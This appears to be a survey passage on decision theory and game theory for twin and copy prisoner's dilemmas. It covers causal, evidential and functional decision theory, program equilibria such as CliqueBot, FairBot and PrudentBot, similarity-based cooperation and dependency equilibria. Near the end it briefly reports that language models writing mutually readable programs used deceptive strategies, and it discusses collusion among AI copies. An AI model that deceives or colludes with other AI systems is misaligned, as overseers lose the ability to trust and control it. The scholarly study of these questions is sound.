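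Neal also argues statistically that if people from one population meet in random pairs, cooperators earn less on average than defectors. Cooperators do better only if the population divides into groups, some more cooperative than others, and people meet members of their own group. Copies are the extreme case of this, since each group contains only an agent and her duplicate, and every cooperator meets a cooperator. For copies, Neal therefore has to rely on his further point that a player has no control over which group she belongs to. This restates the causal premise, and someone who rejects that premise will not find the statistical argument persuasive.

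The causal position looks stranger when we consider timing. If an agent could bind herself to cooperate before being copied, the copy would inherit the commitment. Binding herself would therefore cause both to cooperate, and CDT would recommend it. If she waits until an hour after the copying, CDT recommends defection, even though her aims are the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that a theory that tells agents to abandon it in advance is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. Some causal theorists accept the inconsistency. They can reply that the answers differ because the two decisions have different effects.

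### The deterministic copy

Carlsmith's case against CDT removes every source of mismatch between the players. The player is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy, move it far away and give both systems exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. They are too far apart for any signal to travel between them before both have chosen.

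Barring a malfunction, the player and her copy must make the same choice. Carlsmith asks the reader to imagine that each room has a whiteboard. If the player wants certain words to appear on the copy's board, she need only write them on her own. She couldn't make the two boards differ, even for ten million dollars. Carlsmith concludes that she controls what the copy does, in the sense that matters for choice, though she doesn't cause it. A player who reasons "even if he cooperates, I do better by defecting" is considering an outcome that can't occur, in which the copy cooperates and she defects.

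Leslie (1991) had made a similar argument about an exact double of himself in the other half of the universe. If the double is certain to throw a stone when Leslie does, Leslie can "quasi-cause" the death of a distant bird by throwing one himself. He thought quasi-causation was as good as causation for making sure that something happens, and he complained that Lewis had seen the point without accepting it.

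Carlsmith also objects to the numbers that CDT uses, and the objection can be restated with the standard payoffs. Suppose the player is 99% sure that her copy will defect. By CDT's calculation, cooperating is worth 0.02 and defecting 1.02. But she knows that if she cooperates, the copy does too, so if she learned that she was going to cooperate, she would expect to get 2, not 0.02. A causal theorist can agree, since CDT's figures are meant for comparing the effects of her moves, not for forecasting her payoff in that way. The difference between the figures, 1, is how much she adds to her payoff by defecting. The question is whether this difference should guide her choice when she can never gain it without the copy gaining it too.

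A reader's comment on *Can you control the past* argues that if a mismatch is impossible because the program is deterministic, then one of the two matching outcomes is impossible too. The copied program will either cooperate or defect on these inputs, and if it will defect, mutual cooperation is no more available than a mismatch. Another comment distinguishes two levels of description, arguing that a chess program's move is also predetermined, but its analysis of the alternatives isn't pointless, because that analysis produces the move. This suggests why a deterministic agent should still compare options, but it doesn't settle which options to compare. A causal theorist can say that her comparison, too, is part of what produces her choice.

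Carlsmith's example belongs to a wider dispute about choice in a deterministic world. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case of Ahmed's in which someone likes raising his hand, but would much prefer that the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with the laws of nature, determined that he lowers it. He can't affect the distant past, so CDT seems to imply that he should raise his hand, although doing so guarantees that his stronger preference is not met. Schwarz, who defends CDT, calls this a powerful challenge. Fusco defends CDT against it by treating the laws as predictors and using the fact that an option's value can depend on what one expects to choose. A similar argument would not lead to cooperation in the twin dilemma, because defecting is better by 1 at every value of q.

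Neal, however, has found a case in which CDT recommends taking only one box. If the predictor simulates the player's thoughts in full detail, the player can't tell whether she is the real player or the simulation. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put the million in the box. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half and counts the real player's winnings as the payoff in both. Taking one box then has an expected advantage of half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000, or $499,500.

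This reasoning doesn't carry over to the twin dilemma. Even if a selfish player isn't sure which of the two copies she is, she gets 1 more by defecting either way, because her cooperation benefits only the other copy. If Neal is right, a causal theorist may take one box from a simulating predictor and still defect against a copy, contrary to Lewis's view that the two problems must have the same answer.

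### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares want to keep the cooperation that EDT recommends without treating every correlation as a reason to act. In their million-dollar twin dilemma, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) notices that she and her twin are following the same reasoning, and asks how that reasoning should end. She cooperates because she gets more if it ends in cooperation than if it ends in defection.

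A selfish agent chooses only for herself and gives no weight to her twin's money. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes the rule as choosing the output that does best, counting its effects everywhere the agent's algorithm is running. For a selfish agent, "best" means best for herself.

The idea relies on a kind of dependence that need not involve causation. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. Neither influences the other, but both displays depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. If two calculators both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way. Hofstadter used arithmetic similarly to defend superrationality, but his players matched because each was rational, whereas the calculators match because they compute the same function.

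FDT's expected payoff has the same form as the other two. Let f be the function that the agent computes in order to decide:

FDT: F(a) = P(C if f outputs a)·u(a, C) + P(D if f outputs a)·u(a, D)

To find the probabilities, the agent changes the output of f to a in her model of the world and updates everything that depends on f. CDT works similarly, but the agent changes only her own act and updates only what that act causes. When the other player is an exact copy, changing the output of f changes both moves, so with the standard payoffs F is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

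FDT and EDT give the same answer here but different answers in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion doesn't compute the smoker's decision function, so an FDT agent holds her risk of cancer fixed when she imagines smoking, and she smokes. Followers of EDT who don't use the tickle defence choose not to smoke. *Functional Decision Theory* counts this as a clear failure of EDT, though many defenders of EDT would say that a properly described smoker's choice is not correlated with cancer.

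### What each theory holds fixed

When the other player is an exact copy, the three theories differ over which outcomes a player can choose between. Suppose both copies are about to defect, which would give each a payoff of 1, and one of them considers cooperating. A causal theorist imagines changing her own move while the copy still defects, so she compares 1 with the 0 she would get by cooperating alone. An evidential theorist imagines changing everything that her cooperation would be evidence for, and a functional theorist imagines changing everything that depends on the computation she shares with the copy. Both of them compare 1 with the 2 from mutual cooperation.

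| Theory | What varies with the choice | What stays fixed | Options against an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Her act and its effects | The copy's move, or her probability for it | Outcomes with the same move by the copy |
| EDT | Everything her act is evidence about | Whatever her act is no evidence about | The diagonal |
| FDT | The output of her decision function and whatever depends on it | Everything else, including merely statistical correlates | The diagonal |

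If the other player is only similar, each of an evidential theorist's options is a lottery rather than a single outcome. At a matching probability of 0.9, cooperating gives her a 90% chance of 2 and a 10% chance of 0, while defecting gives her a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of 3. A causal theorist also compares lotteries if she is unsure of the other player's move, but the probability that he cooperates is the same in both.

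Causal decision theory has an agent facing an exact copy compare the actual outcome with one she knows won't happen. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the theory's central defect, because she imagines the correlation failing just when she decides. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* denies that a causal theorist has to imagine anything impossible. When she considers taking one box in Newcomb's problem, she can suppose that her decision process leads to that choice and that the predictor made a mistake. This is a good answer for a fallible predictor. But if she and her copy are deterministic programs with the same inputs, she would have to imagine something like a malfunction in one of them, and it is less obvious why her decision should depend on what would happen if her computer failed.

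### Objections to functional decision theory

Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he later published many of his criticisms. One is that FDT can require supposing something impossible. If a function outputs "defect" on a certain input, it does so as a matter of mathematics, so it could not have output "cooperate" on that input. In an ordinary mathematical proof, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so supposing that the function outputs "cooperate" would imply both that the copy would cooperate and that it would defect.

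Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and their formula takes as given a map of what depends on what. They call the difficulty technical and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about the consequences of conjectures that may be false. This makes it plausible that an agent who doesn't yet know the output can reason about both possibilities, but it doesn't settle which consequences she should draw. Schwarz suggests avoiding the impossibility by having the agent suppose that she is the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem, which could be true. That would be enough in the exact twin case, because a copy is the same kind of agent.

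The claim that FDT agents do better is also open to dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT appears to do at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem (roughly, one whose outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, and not on which theory she follows). Schwarz answers that a causal theorist won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair in this sense, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. He prefers to compare how agents fare once they are in a given situation, and by that measure followers of CDT generally do better. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, and that people who stay silent in the twin dilemma fare better than those who confess. He still thinks confessing is the right choice there, but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

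In Schwarz's procreation example, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, although he already exists and staying childless would not change that. A reader replied that if the father's choice is certain to match the son's, a son who will choose to be childless can't exist. Schwarz answered that he had meant the match to be imperfect. In that version, a childless son can exist, and he is better off than one who follows FDT.

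Schwarz would prefer to build cooperative agents by giving them different goals. An agent who follows causal decision theory will stay silent if she cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own. That may be a sensible way to design agents, but it changes the payoffs, so it doesn't settle what a selfish agent should do.

A forum post, *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, accepts that FDT agents cooperate with exact copies but argues that this result is fragile. Real agents can only approximate the ideal theory, and they will use different shortcuts. Two agents that estimate expected payoffs by different methods compute different functions, so changing one function's output in the model doesn't change the other's. Each agent therefore treats the other's move as fixed and defects. Their choices may still be strongly correlated, since both approximate the same ideal.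 An evidential version of the theory can take that correlation into account, and agents using it would cooperate if the correlation were strong enough.

One solution the post considers is that the agents might assign some probability to running exactly the same program. With the standard payoffs, if the other's move is otherwise independent, that probability would have to be above one half for cooperating to be the better choice. In the million-dollar version, one in a thousand would be enough, but the post argues that there are so many ways to approximate a theory that even a modest probability of an exact match is unrealistic. Another possibility is that two agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems such as the prisoner's dilemma and approximate it only in harder ones. On the post's account, they would then have to draw the line between simple and hard problems in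 exactly the same place, because the post treats a decision theory as a complete table of answers to every problem in a class.

That last requirement is stricter than necessary. Howard's two programs differed in almost everything but called the same subroutine in a prisoner's dilemma, so their moves there depended on the same computation even if their answers elsewhere did not. A comment below the post adds that the computations in an agent's model are practical devices for working out what happens when she decides, and that different agents may reasonably represent them differently. This would let similar agents cooperate, but until someone specifies when two computations count as the same, FDT's answer is clear for exact copies and uncertain for agents who are nearly alike.

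## Choosing programs instead of moves, 1988 to 2023

Functional decision theory leaves open when two agents' computations count as the same. Howard's 1988 version of the prisoner's dilemma avoids that question by having each player submit a computer program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and then cooperates or defects. The players still apply Nash's test, but they choose programs rather than moves.

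Howard took the idea from Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. (A Gödel number encodes an entire program as a single number.) Unlike Howard, Binmore considered cooperation irrational even between players who could read each other's programs, according to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

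### A program that cooperates with its copies

Howard imagined a tournament in which every program plays every other program once. If two programs each simulate the other to choose the best reply, neither ever finishes, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. Defecting is the best reply to either move, so simulating the opponent also seems pointless, and a program that simply defects looks hard to beat.

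Howard's alternative, which he called MIRROR, compares the opponent's text with its own. It cooperates if they are identical and defects if they aren't. Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five unconditional defectors enter the tournament. Each defector meets nine opponents that all defect, so it earns 9 points. Each MIRROR earns 2 points from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

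A program can't recognise its own text by containing a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another, and so on. Howard solved this by writing the program in two parts, a set of instructions and a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with the same passage in quotation marks, so only an identical program passes. Howard's version in BASIC has 37 lines, 18 of which repeat another 18 as data.

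R. P. McAfee had found the same result independently in an unpublished 1984 paper. Tennenholtz found it again in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) and developed a general theory. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the two players' programs are the same and defects otherwise. Later authors call it CliqueBot.

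A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which players choose programs. With the standard payoffs, three of the many possible programs do as follows against each other:

| | CliqueBot | Always defects | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Always defects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Always cooperates** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the two texts differ, so the other player's CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

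Defecting is still the dominant move in the original game. In the larger game, however, a player takes the other's program as fixed, and that program can make different moves against different opponents. Against CliqueBot, she can get a payoff of 2, 1 or 0, but not 3, because CliqueBot would not cooperate with any program that defected against it.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. The other program reads hers, so her choice of program affects its move. In the original problem, neither twin's choice affects the other's.

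Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. If the other player's program always defects, nothing she submits can earn her more than 1.

### Which payoffs programs can support

Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium of any game. His answer depends on each player's threat point, the most she can secure when the others try to minimize her payoff. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the threat point is 1, because the other player can defect and her best reply earns 1. He proved that a combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it by choosing their strategies independently (mixed strategies included) and nobody gets less than her threat point. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, and the best known are about repeated games.

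Tennenholtz proves this by having all the players submit the same program. It lists the strategy each player should follow and the strategies the others can use to hold any one player to her threat point. If all the texts match, each program plays its own player's strategy. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold her to her threat point. She was already getting at least that much, so she gains nothing by deviating.

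In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem permits many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. With the standard payoffs, if one player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, the first gets 1 − p + 2q and the second gets 1 − q + 2p. Both get at least 1 as long as neither cooperates more than twice as often as the other. For example, the first player could always cooperate while the second cooperates only half the time, which gives the first 1 and the second 2.5. The two programs behave differently here, even though their text is identical, because each one's behavior depends on whether it is acting for player 1 or player 2.

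The theorem also gives no reason to expect one of these equilibria over another. In most of the literature, researchers look for good equilibria and assume that the players reach one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead studies players who fail to coordinate.

### Replacing the exact match

CliqueBot compares the programs' texts and ignores what the other program would do. In Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with a computer scientist who studies these games, Oesterheld imagines one player writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". The rule is the same, but the texts differ, so both programs defect. Even one extra space in one of the programs would make both defect, reducing each player's payoff from 2 to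 1.

Howard had already noticed this problem, describing populations that split into minutely different types, each cooperating only with its own kind. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but those who write independently will probably not produce matching programs. More ambitious ways of inspecting the text have not always helped. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing the opponent's code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored it.

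Barasz and colleagues designed programs that search for proofs instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player facing FairBot therefore can't get 3, and her best reply is a program that FairBot can prove will cooperate.

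When FairBot meets another FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other. Mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", the system can also prove P itself. The argument has three steps:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
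2. If P is provable, FairBot's search will find a proof and FairBot will cooperate, which makes P true. The system can establish this by examining FairBot's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. The search succeeds, and both programs cooperate.

The argument also shows that two FairBots can cooperate when their texts differ, even if they are written in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. If A is provable, the second program cooperates, and if B is provable, the first does. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem then applies again, so "A and B" is provable and both programs cooperate.

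A search through all possible proofs might never end, so FairBot in this form isn't a working program. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch showed that programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could earn 3 rather than 2 by defecting against them. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect against such programs. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

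*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes another variant, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. This implication is close to the central claim of the symmetry argument, but the program establishes it with a proof about the opponent's code instead of the shared rationality that Rapoport tried to rely on.

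### Simulating the other player

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that finding proofs about a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. A simpler method is to simulate the opponent, as in the plan Howard rejected, but use randomness to keep the simulation from running forever. The program proposed in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move.

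When two such programs meet, each usually simulates the other, which usually simulates the first, and so on. At each step, the current program stops and cooperates with probability ε. The programs earlier in the chain then copy this, so both players are certain to cooperate. If ε is one tenth, each player's program sets off a chain of nine simulations on average. Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

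If ε is too large, defecting against the program becomes profitable. Suppose that a player's own program cooperates with probability p, and does so in simulations too. The other program then cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p. With the standard payoffs, she expects

1 − p + 2q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

This rises with p as long as ε is below 1/2. Since q rises by 1 − ε for each unit of p, the degree of entanglement δ is 1 − ε. It therefore has to be at least 1/2 for cooperation to be a best reply. Evidential decision theory has the same threshold in the twin dilemma, but here the connection is causal, because the other program runs hers. (Oesterheld's note uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for a lone defector, which raises the limit on ε to 2/3.)

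Oesterheld also showed that the program cooperates with FairBot and the variant that looks for an implication. It also cooperates with PrudentBot, after an adjustment for the small chance of unconditional cooperation. Any two of these four programs form a cooperative equilibrium, whereas CliqueBot and each of the four defect against each other. This is good evidence that the newer programs are less fragile, although nobody has turned this robustness into a formal equilibrium concept. Oesterheld says in Filan's interview that a game theorist who came to see one of his papers found this omission strange.

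Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. When ε is below 1/2, that is more than one, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then support any achievable payoffs that give every player more than her threat point. They also prove that simulation without shared randomness can't support everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

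### Cooperation based on a measure of similarity

Agents can rarely read each other's complete programs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022; presented at a machine-learning conference in 2023) shows that observing a single number can be enough for them to cooperate. Each player submits a policy, a rule that chooses a possibly mixed strategy based on that number. The number measures how different the two policies are and may include random noise. The payoffs are those of the original game.

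In their main example, a policy consists of a threshold. It cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than the threshold, and defects otherwise. If the thresholds are θ₁ and θ₂, player i observes

dᵢ = |θ₁ − θ₂| + Zᵢ,

where each player's noise Zᵢ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the difference between their policies is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate.

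Now suppose that one player lowers her threshold to 1 − x, with x at most 1/2. Her policy is then stricter than the other player's and differs from it by x. She cooperates if x + Z is at most 1 − x, which has probability 1 − 2x. The other player cooperates if x + Z is at most 1, which has probability 1 − x. The table below gives results for several thresholds. Its last column uses a game that gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and in which a lone defector gets 4.

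| Her threshold (the other's is 1) | She cooperates | The other cooperates | Her payoff, standard | Her payoff if cooperation pays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The standard payoffs are the borderline case. If a player lowers her threshold slightly, she gains 2x by defecting more and loses 2x because the other player defects more. Her payoff stays the same, so full cooperation is an equilibrium, but a weak one. The other player's probability of cooperating falls half as fast as hers, so δ is again exactly 1/2. If the payoff for mutual cooperation is 3, any move away from the shared threshold makes her worse off.

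Full cooperation is one of many equilibria in this example. Both players can choose the same threshold, anywhere above 0 and up to 1, and they then cooperate with a probability equal to that threshold. They can also both choose thresholds of 0 or less and always defect.

The shape of the noise matters here, but the amount doesn't, because players can scale their thresholds to match. Suppose the noise has a single peak and can take any value, as in a normal distribution. With the standard payoffs, two thresholds form an equilibrium only if they are equal and no higher than the peak. Since half of a normal distribution lies below its peak, each player can cooperate at most half the time, which limits each to an expected payoff of 1.5.

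The paper's main theorem is another folk theorem. An outcome can be an equilibrium under some measure of difference if and only if it gives each player at least her threat point. The proof uses a measure that gives 0 if both players submit the intended policies and 1 if either deviates. Each policy plays its part in the intended outcome when it observes 0 and punishes the other player when it observes 1. A signal with only two values can therefore support the same outcomes as full access to the other player's code.

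This result depends on being free to choose the measure, which need not reflect similarity in the ordinary sense. With the standard payoffs, some measures allow one player to always cooperate while the other cooperates two-thirds of the time. Such a measure has to treat two different policies as identical, and one of them as different from its own copy.

A second theorem rules out such cases. It applies to symmetric games, such as the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, in which each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on her own move and a part that depends on the other's. The similarity measure must treat the players alike, and no policy may count as more similar to another policy than to its own copy. Each player must also be able to play any strategy with a policy that looks as different as possible from the other's. Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives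 both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. The proof partly uses the fact that the player with the lower payoff can submit a copy of the other's policy.

### Training networks to cooperate with similar networks

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn such policies. They built a more complicated prisoner's dilemma in which each move is a mathematical function. A player cooperates more the closer her function is to one target, and defects more the closer it is to another. Each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. The networks, which had about 9,000 parameters, received a noisy measure of how differently they behaved. The researchers trained them in turn, each to maximize its own score against the other's current version.

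When the networks started from random settings, they generally ended in mutual defection. In all 26 runs, at least one player finished below −5, and the average payoff was −5.26. If the opponent doesn't already reward similarity, defecting is the best reply, so neither network gains by starting to cooperate.

The researchers then added pretraining, in which each network separately learned to do well against a copy of itself and against random networks. With pretraining, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to mutual defection, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average. The networks had cooperated almost fully after pretraining but partly unlearned this when they trained against each other.

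Pretraining a network against a copy of itself amounts to applying the diagonal test, because the copy changes whenever the network does. The experiment therefore shows that best-response learning can preserve some cooperation once another method has produced it, but gives no reason to think that it would discover cooperation on its own.

Kundu and colleagues observe that the game also takes the measure of difference as given. In their own study, they give similarity scores to language models and try to obtain such a measure from the models' behaviour.

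### What the other player can't see

Later work has applied these ideas to more complicated programs and to less complete information. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read each other, and found that the programs used both cooperative and deceptive strategies. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove results about programs that search for proofs.

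They showed that FairBot, with a limit on proof length, defects against a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The second program is FairBot with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged throughout. Exchanging the two words in a proof gives another proof of the same length, so the programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 3, and the more trusting program gets 0.

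Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only partial information about each other. Suppose each player could replace any program she submits with one that makes any move she likes and looks exactly the same to her opponent. Then, without randomisation, program equilibria produce exactly the same outcomes as the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. A player could swap a cooperating program for a defecting one that looks the same, and she would gain 1 because the other program would still cooperate.

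The twins in the original problem are in this position, since neither can observe anything about the other's choice. In a program game, knowing that the other player is her exact copy doesn't help a player unless the other's program can detect a change in hers. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes more than Hofstadter's did, because each agent must be able to predict the other to some extent.

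Program games also do not assume that if a player had chosen a different program, her copy would have done the same. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that nothing in Tennenholtz's theory ensures that the programs would still have matched. A player who considers abandoning CliqueBot therefore expects a mismatch, whereas in the symmetry argument she expects her copy to change with her. If two copies were choosing programs and each expected the other to submit whatever she did, even a program that cooperates unconditionally, without reading the other program, would earn them 2 each.

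Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues say they avoid the philosophical dispute by taking the perspective of the policies' designers. These designers face an ordinary strategic problem, in which each can treat the other's choice of policy as fixed. The dispute returns if the designers are copies who can't see each other's work. The entangled equilibria of 2016 address that case by changing the comparison, without requiring either player to read or predict the other.

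## Equilibrium concepts in which players change together, 2003 to 2015

Program equilibrium changes what the players choose but keeps Nash's test, in which one player deviates while the other's choice stays fixed. Between 2003 and 2015, several theorists kept the original moves and replaced this test with one in which both players change together. Some justified this by what a player believes about the other, and others by what she values or how she reasons.

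### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thought of dependency equilibria in 1982 but dismissed the idea as nonsense. By the time he published it, he had changed his mind about the idea and about Newcomb's problem, where he had long defended taking both boxes. Spohn (2003), *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, gives the full account, and Spohn (2007), *Dependency Equilibria*, gives a shorter one.

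Spohn starts from a joint probability distribution over the four outcomes, which allows the two players' moves to be correlated, whereas Nash's players choose their strategies independently. He treats the probabilities as beliefs about the players, not as a means for them to randomise. The distribution determines how likely one player is to cooperate given that the other cooperates, and how likely given that the other defects. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every action that a player takes with positive probability has the highest conditional expected payoff of all her actions.

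A player's option set therefore contains one lottery for each of her actions, and the probabilities of the other player's actions can differ between lotteries. Evidential decision theory compares the same conditional payoffs.

Correlation alone is not enough for cooperation. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann had defined a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a pair of moves from a joint distribution and tells each player only her own. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the other obeys. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player told to cooperate would get 1 more by defecting if the probabilities of the other's move stayed the same, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. Spohn's player, by contrast, expects those probabilities to change if she defects.

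#### Which distributions qualify

Let g be the probability that the other cooperates if she cooperates, and h the probability that he cooperates if she defects. With the standard payoffs, cooperating gives her 2g and defecting gives her 1 + 2h. If she does each with positive probability, the two must be equal, so

g − h = 1/2.

The degree of entanglement δ is therefore 1/2, the value at which evidential decision theory ranks cooperating and defecting equally. δ must also be 1/2 from the other player's side. Let p and q be the overall probabilities that she and the other player cooperate. The covariance of their moves is δ·p(1 − p) from her side and δ·q(1 − q) from his. Since δ is 1/2 in both, p(1 − p) equals q(1 − q), so either q = p or q = 1 − p. These are the two families of mixed equilibria that Spohn found.

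If q = p, the four outcomes have these probabilities:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | p(1 + p)/2 | p(1 − p)/2 |
| **She defects** | p(1 − p)/2 | (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 |

Each player's expected payoff is 1 + p. When p is one half, both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each defects alone with probability 1/8. They therefore make the same choice with probability 3/4.

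In the second family, q = 1 − p and p lies between 1/3 and 2/3. At one end of that range, she cooperates a third of the time and he does two thirds of the time. Mutual cooperation, mutual defection and her defecting alone each have probability 1/3. She expects a payoff of 2 whichever move she makes, and he expects 1 whichever he makes. This family describes one player taking advantage of another, although neither would expect to gain by changing moves.

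#### Actions with probability zero

If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability h is undefined, because it is conditional on something that has no chance of happening. Spohn mentions three remedies: infinitesimal probabilities, a theory that takes conditional probabilities as basic, and limits. He prefers the second but uses the third because it is more familiar to game theorists. A distribution is then an equilibrium if it is the limit of a sequence of distributions that each give every outcome a positive probability, and if the actions actually used have the highest conditional payoffs in the limit.

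Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if h approaches a value no higher than 1/2, since defecting then gives at most 2. Mutual defection is one if g approaches a value no higher than 1/2, since cooperating then gives at most 1. Suitable sequences exist for both, so both qualify. The outcomes in which only one player cooperates do not, because the cooperator gets 0 and would get at least 1 by defecting.

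The results depend on how the limit is defined. In *Dependency equilibria*, Portakal and Windisch (2024) require the limiting payoffs of all actions to be equal, but allow the approximating numbers to be negative or complex. This lets them study the equilibria with algebraic geometry, but it also admits the two outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma in which only one player cooperates. That is hard to accept if the numbers are supposed to represent beliefs, and Spohn's version is better for the present question.

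His definition still doesn't require the sequence to describe copies. If it did, the chance of a match would have to approach 1, so g would approach 1 and h would approach 0. Mutual defection would then no longer be an equilibrium, since switching to cooperation would bring 2 rather than 1, and only mutual cooperation would remain. Spohn's definition therefore identifies beliefs under which a pattern of play would be stable, and the fact that the other player is a copy has to be added separately, as a reason for having particular beliefs.

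#### Spohn's defence

Dependency equilibria seem to require a causal loop, in which each player's move influences the other's. Spohn replies by citing the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that a correlation between two events may come from a common cause. A player's action results from what Spohn calls the player's decision situation, which includes her beliefs, desires and intentions. Two players' decision situations can be causally connected even if their actions do not affect each other. In *Dependency Equilibria*, an undated paper that develops the theory further, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus give the example of two criminals who worked together for years, and so had plenty of time to form connected beliefs before the police put them in separate cells.

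A causal theorist can accept all this and still defect, just as she can keep smoking in the smoking lesion problem, where a common cause explains the correlation between smoking and cancer. Spohn therefore adds that a player should assess her decision as well as the action it leads to, since the decision can have effects that the action doesn't. In his example, the toxin puzzle, someone receives $10,000 if at midnight she intends to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day. She keeps the money even if she doesn't drink. Spohn thinks that a rational person decides at midnight to drink, collects the money and doesn't reconsider. He treats Newcomb's problem similarly, because the player's settled way of deciding may have led to the prediction.

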